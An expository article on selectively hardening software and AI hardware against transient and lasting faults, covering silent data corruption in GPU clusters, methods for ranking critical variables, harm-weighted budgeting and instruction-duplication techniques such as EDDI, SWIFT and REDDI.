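# Selective hardening against transient faults: from critical variables in software to the internal states of AI systems

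## Transient faults and the cost of protecting everything

Hardening a computer system means adding redundancy or checks to prevent, detect or correct hardware faults. Selective hardening protects only the parts of the system whose corruption would do the most harm. Engineers developed it for software in spacecraft, railways and similar settings, where radiation or electrical disturbance occasionally changes a stored value and one wrong value can have serious consequences.

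The more familiar approach is to protect everything, usually by computing each result two or three times and comparing the results. In *An Efficient Approach towards Mitigating Soft Errors Risks*, Sadi, Khan and colleagues (2011) objected that such methods slow a program down by guarding all of it equally, although some parts are far more sensitive than others. They proposed guarding only the "critical variables", chosen largely by how many other values depend on them, and the "critical blocks" of code that decide which way a program branches. It is still an open question whether selective protection can work for an AI system, where the values that might need guarding include billions of learned numbers as well as ordinary settings such as permissions.

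For example, a small program might keep a train below a speed limit. It stores the limit, the latest reading from a speed sensor, and the colour of the driver's display. Many times a second, it takes a new reading, compares it with the limit, and brakes if the reading is higher. If a bit flips in the colour, the error is an annoyance. A flip in the reading may make the train brake needlessly or fail to brake for a moment, but a new reading soon overwrites the error. A wrong limit stays in memory and corrupts every later comparison, so the train could run too fast until someone restarts the program. Uniform protection devotes as many resources to the colour as to the limit.

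### From a particle strike to a wrong result

An energetic particle, such as a neutron from cosmic radiation, can pass through a chip and leave a track of free electric charge. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its bit flips. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It is one form of transient fault, a temporary disturbance that changes a value without permanently damaging the device. The resulting wrong value is called a soft error. Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024), in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, distinguish transient faults from permanent ones, which last until someone repairs or replaces the component, and from intermittent ones, which disappear and return.

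Most soft errors are masked, meaning that they have no effect on the program's result. The program may overwrite the value before reading it, or the flip may land in data that is no longer needed. An error that is not masked can crash the program, for instance by producing an instruction that the processor does not recognise, or it can cause an endless loop. It can also cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer without warning. This is usually the most worrying outcome, because nobody knows that there is anything to repair.

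Baroffio, Reghenzani and Fornaciari (2024), in *Enhanced Compiler Technology for Software-based Hardware Fault Detection*, measured the proportions by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting values to observe the effects. They flipped 60,000 bits in a microcontroller running FreeRTOS, an open-source operating system for devices that must respond on time. Without protection, 97.1% of the flips had no effect, 1.3% were caught by the hardware, 0.93% caused endless loops, and 0.63% silently corrupted the output. So many flips had no effect partly because the injector chose locations in proportion to their size. Only about one flip in 1,281 hit a processor register, which holds values in immediate use, and many of the others presumably hit memory that the program was not about to read.

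The effect of a fault also depends on which bit flips. Suppose the train's limit is 70, which is 01000110 in eight binary digits. If the last digit flips, the limit becomes 71 and nobody notices. Sadi and colleagues use the same number as their example and flip the fifth digit, which gives 01001110, or 78. If the first digit flips, the result is 11000110, or 198, and the train in effect has no limit. If the second digit flips, the limit becomes 6 and the train crawls, which is inconvenient but safe.

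AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, in which some bits hold an exponent, so the size of the error depends far more on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Treating a fault as a single flipped bit is a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in the logic gates of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The simulation took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the flip patterns, and some results turned into zero, infinity or "not a number". Wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals instead of independently. A test that flips one random bit at a time may therefore be a poor guide to how a faulty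 GPU behaves.

### What full protection costs

Error-correcting memory has the lowest overhead of the standard protections. It stores extra check bits with each word, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data, and uses them to find and correct a single flipped bit. The usual codes can also detect but not correct two flipped bits, and they may miss larger errors. AI hardware could hardly work without it. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators that found an average of 35 errors per device per month in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip.

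Some errors are too large for these codes. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists ten double-bit errors on the H100 GPUs of one computing cluster, and according to *RangeGuard*, a single defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or about every 18 hours. Those failures were at least visible, but error-correcting memory has a more basic limitation. It protects values only while they are in memory, so it cannot detect a wrong calculation. If the arithmetic unit computes 198 instead of 70, the memory stores 198 with valid check bits.

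Duplication with comparison also covers the arithmetic. The system runs two copies of a computation and compares the results. A mismatch reveals an error but not which copy is right, so correcting the error requires a further step, such as computing again or restoring a reference copy, a value already known to be correct.

Baroffio and colleagues tested a thorough software version of this. Their compiler duplicated nearly every instruction, compared the copies before each store, branch and function call, and checked that the program moved between blocks of code in a legal order. Silent corruptions fell from 375 in 60,000 flips to between 9 and 13, depending on how the order was checked. Endless loops fell by only about half. On average, programs took 4.7 to 8.2 times as long to run, and their code was 4.5 to 9.6 times as large. Much of this overhead comes from the comparisons, since duplication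 alone would account for a factor of only about two. A variant that duplicated the instructions but compared the copies at fewer, selected points took 2.8 times as long. It let through 13 silent corruptions, compared with 10 for the equivalent full version, a difference well within chance.

These results measure fault coverage, the share of a stated class of faults that a protection catches. The class here is silent corruption of a test program's output, and a wrong display colour would count the same as a wrong speed limit. The experiment did not measure dangerous coverage, the share of expected harm that a protection prevents.

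Triplication with voting runs three copies and takes the majority answer, so the system can keep running when one copy is wrong. It needs about three times the hardware or time, plus a voter. It fails if two copies go wrong in the same way or if the voter malfunctions. Extra copies don't help when the input is bad, because three computers that receive the same faulty sensor reading will agree on the same wrong answer. Makers of safety-critical systems often accept the overhead. For ordinary data-centre chips, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, point to large increases in energy use, running time and chip area. Triplicating a training run on 10,000 GPUs would require another 20,000 GPUs.

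### The parts of a language model that a fault can reach

A running language model consists of numbers in memory and a long series of matrix multiplications that use them. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay fixed while it answers questions. Activations are the intermediate results it computes, layer by layer, from the weights and a particular input. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps intermediate results for the context so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each token.

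Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a fault injector for language models that separates two of these cases. It imitates a fault in the arithmetic by altering an activation just after the model computes it, and a fault in memory by altering a weight just before the model uses it.

How long the error lasts depends on where the fault occurs. A fault in an activation affects one computation, and often nothing else. But the wrong activation may lead to a wrong token, which the model then reads as part of its context, or it may enter the key-value cache, which the model uses at every later step of the answer. A corrupted weight lasts longer, because the model keeps using it for every request from every user until the operator reloads the weights from a clean copy. In the train example, an activation is like the sensor reading and a weight is like the speed limit. But unlike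 the speed limit, which is a single named variable, a model's weights number in the billions and have no labels showing which ones matter.

### How often AI hardware corrupts results silently

The most direct field evidence comes from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that ran inside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. For matrix multiplications, AEGIS compares two sums that should be equal if the arithmetic is right. Where training already computes the same result twice to save memory, it compares short fingerprints of the two results. If the sums disagree by a suspicious amount, AEGIS repeats the calculation during an idle moment and reports an incident only if the repetition confirms the error. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

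AEGIS found 18 silent corruptions on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure in training. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time, and other tests found one more faulty GPU whose errors were in operations AEGIS did not cover.

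Figures from other companies are similar. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, cite Meta's experience on about 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That also works out to about one case every eight days. They add that Google sees a case every one to two weeks in clusters of TPUs, its own AI chips.

Radiation seems to cause very little of this corruption. Every corruption that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days. One GPU passed all its offline tests immediately after a reboot but began corrupting results again a month later. They conclude that lasting hardware faults, not transient ones, caused most of the corruption they saw.

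AEGIS would presumably miss a weight that flipped in memory before both calculations, because both would use the flipped weight and their results would match. Error-correcting memory should catch most such flips, but perhaps not all. On one of the faulty machines, a single bit of a stored intermediate value changed between writing and reading, and the memory's error correction reported no error.

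Researchers differ on what makes chips defective. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective chips at ByteDance. A quarter had failed tests before deployment, while 40% began to corrupt data only around a year into service, which the researchers attribute to circuits degrading under heavy use. The number of memory errors on a GPU did not correlate with its silent corruptions, so this standard warning sign did not help identify the defective chips. Mitra and colleagues at Google blame manufacturing defects that factory tests miss. They estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million silently corrupt data. Known defective AI accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one in about 1,100 hours, which they describe as far above the rate of soft errors from radiation. The two accounts overlap, since Google's count includes chips that pass their first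 tests and degrade early in service. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for soft errors, though it gives no time period for either figure.

Radiation becomes a serious source of error above the atmosphere. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, placed one of Google's TPUs in a proton beam to imitate the radiation in low Earth orbit. They saw about one silent corruption for every 17 rad of absorbed radiation. They expect a shielded chip to absorb 150 rad a year, so it would have about nine silent corruptions a year. If the chip gave one answer per second, on the order of one in three million answers would be affected. They think this rate is likely acceptable for answering queries, but leave open how it would affect training.

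The remedy for a fault depends on whether it is transient or comes from a defective chip. Computing a value twice on the same chip exposes a transient fault, because the disturbance has passed by the second attempt. A defective unit can produce the same wrong result both times. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU whose double-precision matrix multiplications were wrong on every run. Detecting such a fault requires comparing results with those from a different chip, and the lasting fix is to take the defective chip out of service. A wrong value does much the same harm in either case, so the choice of which values to protect does not depend on whether radiation caused the fault.

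## Deciding which variables are critical

Anyone reading the train program can see that the speed limit matters more than the display colour. Most programs are too large to judge by eye, so engineers need a procedure that ranks the values. They also need to define "critical", because researchers use the word for two properties. A value may be critical because many other values depend on it, or because it depends on many other values.

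### Dependency graphs

A short loop published by Sadi and colleagues contains both kinds. While i is greater than 1, the loop lowers a by 1, raises b by 1, replaces x with x − y + b, adds z to y, and raises j and z by 1. (As printed, the loop would never end because nothing in it changes i, but it still shows the dependencies.) An error in i can start or stop the whole loop and so affect all six other variables. An error in x affects only later values of x, but errors in b, y, z and i can spread to x.

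These variables need different protection. An error in i does wide damage, so i is worth protecting at its source, for example with a second copy. The end of the chain, x, is a good place for a check, because one check there can detect errors that began in any variable feeding it. It would not detect errors in a or j, which never feed x.

Sadi and colleagues rank variables by their dependencies. They count data dependencies, where one value is used to calculate another, and control dependencies, where one value determines whether the program calculates another. They give no formula or cut-off for how many dependencies make a variable critical. Their program then computes the critical variables in each critical block twice and restores a backup if the results differ.

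Their argument for checking only the critical variables is sound when those variables are computed from the others, because an error in an earlier result will usually show up in the later results that depend on it. They then apply the same reasoning to a "root" variable on which the others depend, and claim that an error in any other variable "will ultimately be propagated to the root node". This is generally wrong, because errors travel in the same direction as data, away from the root. Suppose the train program computes a warning threshold of 65 from the limit of 70. If a bit flips in the threshold, both copies of the limit still hold 70, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The claim holds only where a loop feeds later results back into the root.

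Sadi and colleagues define critical variables as those highly sensitive to errors, which is close to the wording in *Automated Derivation of Application-aware Error Detectors Using Static Analysis* (Pattabiraman, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2009). But Pattabiraman, Kalbarczyk and Iyer build each check from the variable's backward slice, which is every part of the program that can influence its value. Recomputing the slice can expose an error that began several steps earlier, which recomputing only the last step would miss because both attempts start from the same wrong input. Pattabiraman's doctoral thesis, *Automated Derivation of Application-Aware Error and Attack Detectors* (2009), raises the same objection to an older method that ranked variables by how long they lived and how many others they affected. That method guarded against errors that started in the critical variable but missed those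 that arrived from elsewhere.

The thesis also tests which kind of value is better to check. Its measures, some of which Pattabiraman, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2005) introduced, come from a dynamic dependency graph, which records one run of the program with a node for every value produced and an arrow from each value to those computed from it. Fan-out is the number of values computed directly from a given value. Lifetime is the longest gap, in executed instructions, between writing a value and using it. Cover is the number of values from which an error can reach the given value before the program crashes.

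Pattabiraman ranked the locations in six programs by each measure and flipped single bits at random, 5,000 times for each combination of program, input and measure. A hypothetical detector at a location caught any departure from the value in a fault-free run. In three of the four small programs, a single detector placed by fan-out caught roughly 90% of crashes. In the two large programs, a compiler and a language interpreter, it caught 50–60%. Detectors placed by cover did worse, which is surprising if one expects checks to work best on values that collect errors. Pattabiraman's explanation is that a program has only a few values with very high fan-out but many points at which it might crash.

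This result doesn't support the claim about the root. The ideal detectors had the correct value to compare against, so they could detect an error wherever it had started. Many of the high fan-out locations were also stack or frame pointers, which hold memory addresses that the program uses constantly. A program usually computes each new stack pointer from the previous one, so these pointers presumably pick up earlier errors as well as spread them.

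A single detector chosen by lifetime caught less than 40% of crashes in the compiler. With 25 detectors the figure reached 90%, and with 100 it reached 99%, more than fan-out achieved. Values with long lifetimes are typically global variables and constants, such as the train's speed limit.

Nakka, Pattabiraman and Iyer (2007), in *Processor-level Selective Replication*, turned these measures into a selection procedure and tried it on four programs of roughly 370 to 730 lines. They built a dependency graph for each of 100 inputs and identified 50 critical variables using injected faults and measures such as fan-out and lifetime. They then traced each variable backwards through the graph to find every instruction that had directly or indirectly affected it. The processor duplicated all of these instructions, with well under half the overhead of duplicating everything. The procedure therefore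 uses both meanings of "critical", because it picks influential variables and then protects whatever feeds them.

A dependency graph is easy to build, since it needs only a compiler analysis or a recorded run for each input. It shows where an error can spread, but not whether the error will persist or cause harm. If the train program redraws hundreds of pixels from the display colour, the colour may have a higher fan-out than the speed limit. The measures also favour values whose corruption causes a crash. In Pattabiraman's experiment, detectors placed by fan-out caught only 30–70% of silent corruptions. In Nakka and colleagues' tests, 1.9% of the instruction errors that had any effect silently corrupted the output under selective duplication, compared with 0.6% under full duplication and 21.9% with no protection.

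### Fault injection

Fault injection replaces the guess about where errors go with a measurement. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2004), in *EPIC*, divide a program into modules that exchange signals. They corrupt one input of a module, run it, and compare its outputs with a recording of a fault-free run. If 1,000 errors in an input change a certain output 300 times, the "permeability" of that pair is 0.3. Multiplying the permeabilities along a path gives the weight of the path. A signal that reaches the system's output by paths with weights w₁, w₂ and so on has an impact of

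1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…

Two paths with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, give an impact of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. This would be the probability of an error reaching the output if the paths were independent, but they rarely are, so Hiller and colleagues use the figure only to rank signals. They calculate a separate measure, exposure, from the permeabilities on the way into a signal. Their method therefore distinguishes two kinds of critical signal: those with high impact, which spread errors to the output, and those with high exposure, which collect errors.

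The main drawback is the number of runs. Estimating one probability to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 2,400 injections, so a program with 1,000 instructions may need more than two million. Testing combinations of protected parts multiplies that number. In *SHARC*, Isaza-González, Restrepo-Calle and colleagues (2018) compared every way of protecting up to five processor registers. Most of their small programs needed 32 versions, each with 10,000 injected faults per register, or at least 1.6 million runs per program.

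Rare outcomes are hard to find even with this much effort. If one fault in 10,000 leads to a disaster, a campaign of 3,000 injections has about a 74% chance of missing it. The results also depend on the kind of error injected. An earlier paper by Hiller and colleagues, *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors* (2002), found that its coverage estimates were sensitive to this choice. A ranking based on single-bit flips may therefore be unreliable for hardware whose faults change several bits at once, as simulated faults in GPU logic often did.

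### Prediction from program features

Injecting faults into a few programs and applying the lessons to others avoids much of this work. In *SDCTune*, Lu and Pattabiraman (2014) began with four programs and found that the 10% of instructions that ran most often accounted for 85% of silent corruptions. Even among these instructions, the risk varied widely. In one short block of a file-compression program, a fault in the result of one instruction silently corrupted the output 71% of the time, compared with 12% for another instruction.

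The effect of a fault depended on how the program used the value afterwards. Faults in values used to calculate memory addresses but not to make comparisons led to silent corruption only about 23% of the time, because a wrong address usually crashes the program. For values used in comparisons but not in addresses, the figure was 67%. This partly supports Sadi and colleagues' attention to the code that decides branches. However, marking every branch as critical wastes effort on branches that faults are unlikely to change. For example, the compression program tests whether a counter equals zero, which is seldom true, and a flipped bit is unlikely to make it true.

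To analyse a new program, SDCTune first estimates the probability of silent corruption for each stored value and comparison. For one class of values used in addresses, the estimate is 0.878 − 0.012 × the value's width in bits, which gives 49% for a 32-bit value and 11% for a 64-bit one. The estimate falls with width because wider values have more high bits, and a flip in one of those usually produces an impossible address. SDCTune then works backwards through the chain of calculations, lowering the estimate wherever an operation tends to mask the error or crash the program. An address calculation, for example, lowers it by 75%. Finally, SDCTune counts how often each instruction runs on representative inputs.

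The whole process took 24 minutes per program on average, including inserting the checks. Fault injection took between a few hours and a few days just to measure each program's overall rate of silent corruption. Lu and Pattabiraman tested the selection on six programs that they had not used to build the model. The checks caught 39% of silent corruptions on average when limited to 10% extra running time, and 75% when limited to 30%. Duplicating everything added 74% to the running time.

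A later version, *Configurable Detection of SDC-causing Errors in Programs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2015), used machine learning to build the model from 66 features of stored values and 67 of comparisons, such as how often an instruction ran and whether a comparison could end a loop. The automatic model needed much less human effort but chose what to protect somewhat less well. It caught 62–96% more silent corruptions per unit of overhead than full duplication did, while the hand-tuned model caught 78–165% more. *IPAS* (Laguna, Schulz and colleagues, 2016) also used machine learning, to find the instructions in scientific programs whose faults reach the final output. Duplicating only those instructions removed up to 90% of output corruptions in five programs, which then took 1.04 to 1.35 times as long to run.

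SDCTune is better at ranking programs by risk than at estimating that risk. It predicted a silent corruption rate of 11.5% for a financial program whose measured rate was 4.1%. Its predictions may be accurate enough for choosing what to protect, but not for stating how much risk remains. The choice also depends on the inputs used for profiling, and may suit other inputs less well. More fundamentally, the model counts every wrong output equally, whether the error is small or disastrous, though the user can exclude outputs that don't matter, such as timing statistics.

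### Formal verification of a safety property

*A Formal Verification Approach to Safeguard Controller Variables from Single Event Upset* (Ganesha and Chakrabarti, 2025) starts from a safety property, which states what the system must never do. This can be much weaker than requiring correct output. In one example, a controller's output must not stay outside its permitted range for five control cycles in a row. A single wrong value is acceptable because a heater or motor responds too slowly for it to matter.

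They call a variable "conditionally relevant" if a random change to it can alter whether the property holds, for at least one possible sequence of inputs. Usually the property holds without the upset and fails with it, but they also count cases in which the upset prevents a violation. For a property like the controller's, the train's sensor reading would probably not be conditionally relevant under a single upset, but the speed limit would be.

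Their procedure begins with program slicing, which removes all the code that cannot influence the property. It then places two copies of the remaining program side by side and adds code to one that flips a bit in the variable being examined. A model checker, a tool that systematically searches a program's possible behaviours, looks for inputs and a bit position that make the copies differ on the property. If it finds any, it produces the failing run as evidence. Otherwise, the variable can go in an unprotected part of the chip. The procedure then moves on to the next variable.

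Their introductory example shows what model checking adds to slicing. A loop runs seven times, and the final output must not exceed 10. If an input x is greater than 10, the program sets the output to 1 or 2, depending on a second input, y. Otherwise it adds 1 to the output on each pass, taking it from 4 to 11. The output depends on y, so slicing keeps y. But y only selects between two safe values, so an upset in y cannot push the output above 10. Across three programs of 30 to 45 lines, slicing kept 12 variables, and the model checker found that four of them were not critical.

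A proof could in principle find the rare disaster that random injection would miss, but the evidence so far comes from very small programs. The method handles only programs with a single procedure, and the number of behaviours a model checker must consider tends to grow very quickly with program size. Ganesha and Chakrabarti used bounded checking, which follows loops only up to a fixed depth, and they leave a guarantee over all states to future work. The simplified code in their paper also flips the bit only when the program first uses the variable, so it would miss an upset that does harm only if it comes later.

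The result also depends on the safety property, which an engineer has to write by hand. If the property for the train covers the brakes but not the doors, the method may classify a variable that controls the doors as irrelevant.

### Choosing within a budget

Once each part of a program has an estimated risk, choosing what to protect becomes a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Let tᵢ be the share of execution cycles that part i takes, and pᵢ the probability that a fault there silently corrupts the output. Duplicating the part increases execution time by a fraction of roughly tᵢ. The benefit is tᵢ × pᵢ, because a part that runs for longer is exposed to more faults. The goal is to choose the parts that give the largest total benefit while keeping the total added time within a set limit. Lu and Pattabiraman state the problem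 this way, with the number of executed instructions in place of cycles, and in the later version they solve it with a standard algorithm.

Suppose a program has four parts. The last column of the table will matter shortly.

| Part | Share of cycles | Probability of silent corruption | Benefit | Share of silent corruptions | Share of harm if D is 100 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 | 42.0% | 6.4% |
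| B | 20% | 0.30 | 0.060 | 42.0% | 6.4% |
| C | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| D | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 5.6% | 85.6% |

Protecting A and B takes 30% of cycles and covers 0.120 of a total of 0.143, or about 84% of silent corruptions. No other choice does better, even with a budget of 50%. Selective hardening looks very attractive here because the risky parts take little time. But in a fluid simulation that Lu and Pattabiraman tested, nearly all the risky instructions were also the most frequently executed. Few of them fitted within the budget, and the selected checks caught less per unit of overhead than full duplication.

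The overhead and benefit of protecting a variable often depend on which others are already protected, but the formula assumes they add up. The backward slices of two variables may overlap, in which case protecting the second adds less overhead than protecting it alone would. The benefit can even be negative, because protective code is itself exposed to faults. Isaza-González and colleagues protected registers by triplication with voting. In a program that adds matrices, 97.7% of injected faults were harmless with three registers protected, but only 96.0% with all five. One reason is that a fault can strike a register after the vote has checked its value but before the program uses it. They recommend ranking the remaining registers again after protecting each one.

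Cycles are a reasonable measure of exposure to arithmetic errors, but they can understate exposure to memory faults. The train's speed limit uses almost no cycles but stays in memory all day, so a particle has far more opportunity to corrupt it than its share of cycles suggests.

### Weighting faults by the harm they cause

Suppose that a corruption of D is 100 times as harmful as a corruption of any other part, perhaps because D controls the brakes and the others produce reports. Weighted by harm, D's contribution rises from 0.008 to 0.8, and the total from 0.143 to 0.935. Protecting A and B still covers 84% of silent corruptions, but only about 13% of the expected harm. Protecting A and D covers about 92% of the harm, with an overhead of 50% of cycles. A and D together account for less than half of silent corruptions, so they would look like a poor choice if harm were ignored.

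The general formula adds up the harm that remains in each part:

Residual harm = Σ λᵢ × hᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the rate of faults in part i, hᵢ is the expected harm per fault when nothing catches it, and cᵢ is the share of that part's faults that the protection catches in time to prevent the harm. The expected harm hᵢ is the average severity of a fault's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Dangerous coverage is the proportion by which protection reduces total expected harm. In the example, residual harm falls from 0.935 to 0.815 if the engineer protects A and B, and to 0.075 if the engineer protects A and D.

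These figures assume perfect checks. If the check on D misses one fault in ten, 0.08 of harm remains, which is more than B causes when unprotected. Detection also has to lead to a safe response. Stopping the program is usually enough for a calculation that someone can repeat, but on a train the brakes must also come on.

Hiller and colleagues used an early form of this weighting because they reasoned that an error that is unlikely to spread may still do severe damage if it does. In their method, the designer gives each output of the system an importance between 0 and 1, and a signal's criticality combines these values with its impact on each output. Thomas and Pattabiraman, in *Error Detector Placement for Soft-Computing Applications*, use a single threshold instead. For programs such as video players, they ignore small deviations, such as one wrong pixel, and place detectors only for "egregious"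 ones, such as a ruined frame. Their detectors caught 82% of the egregious deviations on average. A safety property also acts as a single threshold, since every violation of it counts the same.

Someone has to choose the weights, and nobody can say with confidence that one failure is exactly 100 times as bad as another. Choosing what to protect may not require that precision. With a budget of 50% of cycles, A and D are the best pair to protect if corrupting D is more than 7.5 times as harmful as corrupting any other variable. The estimate of dangerous coverage is more sensitive to the weights. Protecting A and D prevents about 65% of the expected harm if corrupting D is 10 times as harmful, and 92% if it is 100 times as harmful.

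## Duplicating critical variables and recovering from a mismatch

After an engineer identifies the speed limit as a critical variable, the program must still detect when its value is wrong and recover the correct one. Sadi and colleagues propose doing both in software.

### Computing a block twice

Their method divides the program into blocks, marks the critical ones, and stores a backup of the whole program in memory. When the program reaches a critical block, it runs the block twice and keeps both sets of results. If the results match, it moves on to the next block. If they differ, it reports a soft error, replaces the block with the copy from the backup, and continues from there.

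When a block runs twice, both runs have to start from the same saved values. In the example loop, each pass raises z by 1. If the second run started where the first one ended, it would raise z again, and the results would differ even without a fault. A working version therefore also needs somewhere safe to keep the saved values.

Sadi and colleagues expect the two runs to disagree after a soft error because such an error "has neither repetitive occurrence nor long lasting effect". That is true of a disturbance in the arithmetic circuits, but a flipped bit in memory stays flipped until something overwrites it. If the stored limit changes from 70 to 198 before the first run, both runs read 198 and agree. They can also agree on a wrong result if a bit flips in the block's instructions before the first run.

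This makes the backup less useful than it looks. The stored program is usually intact when the two runs disagree, so running the block again would be enough. Damage to the stored program usually leaves the two runs in agreement, and nothing triggers the restoration. The backup helps mainly if the damage happens between the two runs. It also holds the program as it was at the start, which is fine for a constant such as the speed limit, but the original value of a distance counter would be hours out of date.

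The method also assumes that the backup itself contains no soft errors. Sadi and colleagues suggest ensuring this with measures such as parity bits, checksums and error-correcting codes. Simple parity bits and checksums can show that the backup is damaged but cannot repair it, so the program would have no correct copy to restore. An error-correcting code can repair a single flipped bit, provided that the system reads and corrects the backup regularly, before a second bit flips in the same word. Without such measures, the backup is as vulnerable as the original, and restoring from it could replace a good block with a bad one. If the system has memory reliable enough for the backup, it could also keep the working copy there.

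Sadi and colleagues evaluated the method with a simulator they built, in which the user flips bits by hand in a program's variables or instructions. They present charts showing that their method saves time and memory. They do not report how many faults they injected, what share the method detected, or how often the program recovered. They compare their method with three alternatives only in theory, in a table with entries such as "at least double" for memory. Their results therefore support the claim that checking fewer variables takes less time and memory, but they do not show how many errors the method misses.

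### Duplication by a compiler

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add the second computation automatically, as in the tests by Baroffio and colleagues. Their compiler builds on EDDI ("error detection by duplicated instructions"). *Error Detection by duplicated instructions in superscalar processors*, by Oh, Shirvani and McCluskey, describes how the second copy of each calculation uses registers the program would otherwise leave idle. In that paper's fault-injection tests, the share of flipped bits with harmful effects fell from 20% to 1.5%. *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026) cites Stanford's work on the ARGOS satellite as an example of instruction duplication in a real mission.

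Suppose that the train program lowers the limit for track works and also changes the display colour:

```
limit  = base - cut
colour = shade + 1
store limit, colour
```

EDDI duplicates everything. A prime marks the second copy of a value:

```
limit   = base  - cut
limit'  = base' - cut'
colour  = shade  + 1
colour' = shade' + 1
if limit ≠ limit' or colour ≠ colour': report an error
store limit, limit', colour, colour'
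```

A selective version duplicates only what concerns the limit:

```
limit  = base  - cut
limit' = base' - cut'
colour = shade + 1
if limit ≠ limit': report an error
store limit, limit', colour
```

REDDI, or "recursive EDDI", generates this kind of selectively hardened code. Corigliano, Baroffio and colleagues designed it for systems that run critical and non-critical software on the same computer (*Hardening On-Board Software*, 2025). The developer marks a variable or function as critical, and REDDI duplicates it, along with everything needed to compute it and everything that depends on it. A second annotation makes the program call a function twice without duplicating its contents, which is useful for libraries without source code. A third excludes functions that operate hardware, because a repeated call might have a real effect.

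*SWIFT* (Reis, Chang and colleagues, 2005) introduced a technique that saves effort in a different way. It repeats the calculations but stores only one copy of each result, relying on error-correcting memory to protect it. In the example, SWIFT would compare `limit` with `limit'` and then store only `limit`. When the program needs the value again, SWIFT loads it once and copies it into a second register. Chang, Reis and August (2006) explain in *Automatic Instruction-Level Software-Only Recovery* that SWIFT avoids a second load because some addresses belong to devices instead of ordinary memory, and an extra read could trigger an unwanted operation.

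### What recomputation misses

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results can detect only an error that arises during one of the runs. If a stored input has already changed to a wrong value, both runs use that value and their results match. To detect the change, the program needs a separately stored copy of the input and must use that copy for one of the runs.

Even this comparison can miss the error for a while. Suppose the limit has changed to 198, the copy still holds 70, and the train is travelling at 60. Both calculations give the same result: the train does not need to brake. The results differ only when the train exceeds 70, and by then a second fault may have damaged the copy. Comparing the two stored limits directly would reveal the error sooner.

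A value needs a second stored copy or an error-correcting code if it must survive from one computation to the next and the program cannot obtain it again from a protected source. Examples include the speed limit, a running total of distance travelled, and the starting values saved for a second run. A value that the program recalculates on every pass, such as a warning threshold five below the limit, only needs to be computed twice, each time from a different copy of the limit. The program must also calculate each copy's new value separately, because an error in a single shared calculation would give both copies the same wrong value.

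Data that enters from outside the protected code is harder to protect. In SWIFT, if a bit flips after the program loads a value but before it makes the second copy, both copies will be wrong. When unprotected code calls a function protected by REDDI, some of the inputs may have no duplicate, so REDDI copies them just before the call, including any errors they already contain. In Nakka and colleagues' processor, duplicated instructions likewise share any input that comes from an unduplicated instruction. Protecting only part of a program creates more places where unprotected data enters protected code than protecting all of it.

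A value is also vulnerable between being checked and being used, as with the triplicated registers that Isaza-González and colleagues tested. Chang and colleagues note that placing the check close to the use shortens this interval but cannot eliminate it. A flipped bit can also turn a harmless instruction into one that writes to memory or jumps elsewhere, with no check before it.

Fault-injection tests can miss these weaknesses. When Nakka and colleagues corrupted the results of instructions, full duplication detected every error. They explain that each fault changed only one of the two copies, so a mismatch was certain. They did not test a wrong input shared by both copies.

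### Recovering from a mismatch

The simplest response to a mismatch is to try again. *Dual Use of Superscalar Datapath for Transient-Fault Detection and Recovery* (Ray, Hoe and Falsafi, 2001) describes a processor that restarts from the failed instruction. Checking for errors reduced its throughput by 2% to 45%, depending on the program, and recovering from them caused little further slowdown. Retrying works if the fault disturbed a calculation but left the stored inputs intact. If two stored copies disagree, every retry will give the same mismatch, so the program needs a limit on retries and a fallback when it reaches that limit.

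To allow rolling back, the system saves its state from time to time. After a mismatch, it restores the last saved state and repeats the work since then. This can repair a damaged variable, but only if the last save came before the damage. Rolling back also cannot undo actions in the outside world, such as opening the train's doors.

With three copies, the program can take a majority vote and continue. Chang and colleagues built SWIFT-R, a version of SWIFT that does this, and tested it on 27 programs by flipping one register bit per run. Silent corruptions fell from 7.82% of runs to 0.81%, and crashes from 18% to 1.93%. The programs took 1.99 times as long on average. The slowdown was well below threefold partly because the processor had spare capacity for the extra instructions, and partly because SWIFT-R did not triplicate floating-point calculations.

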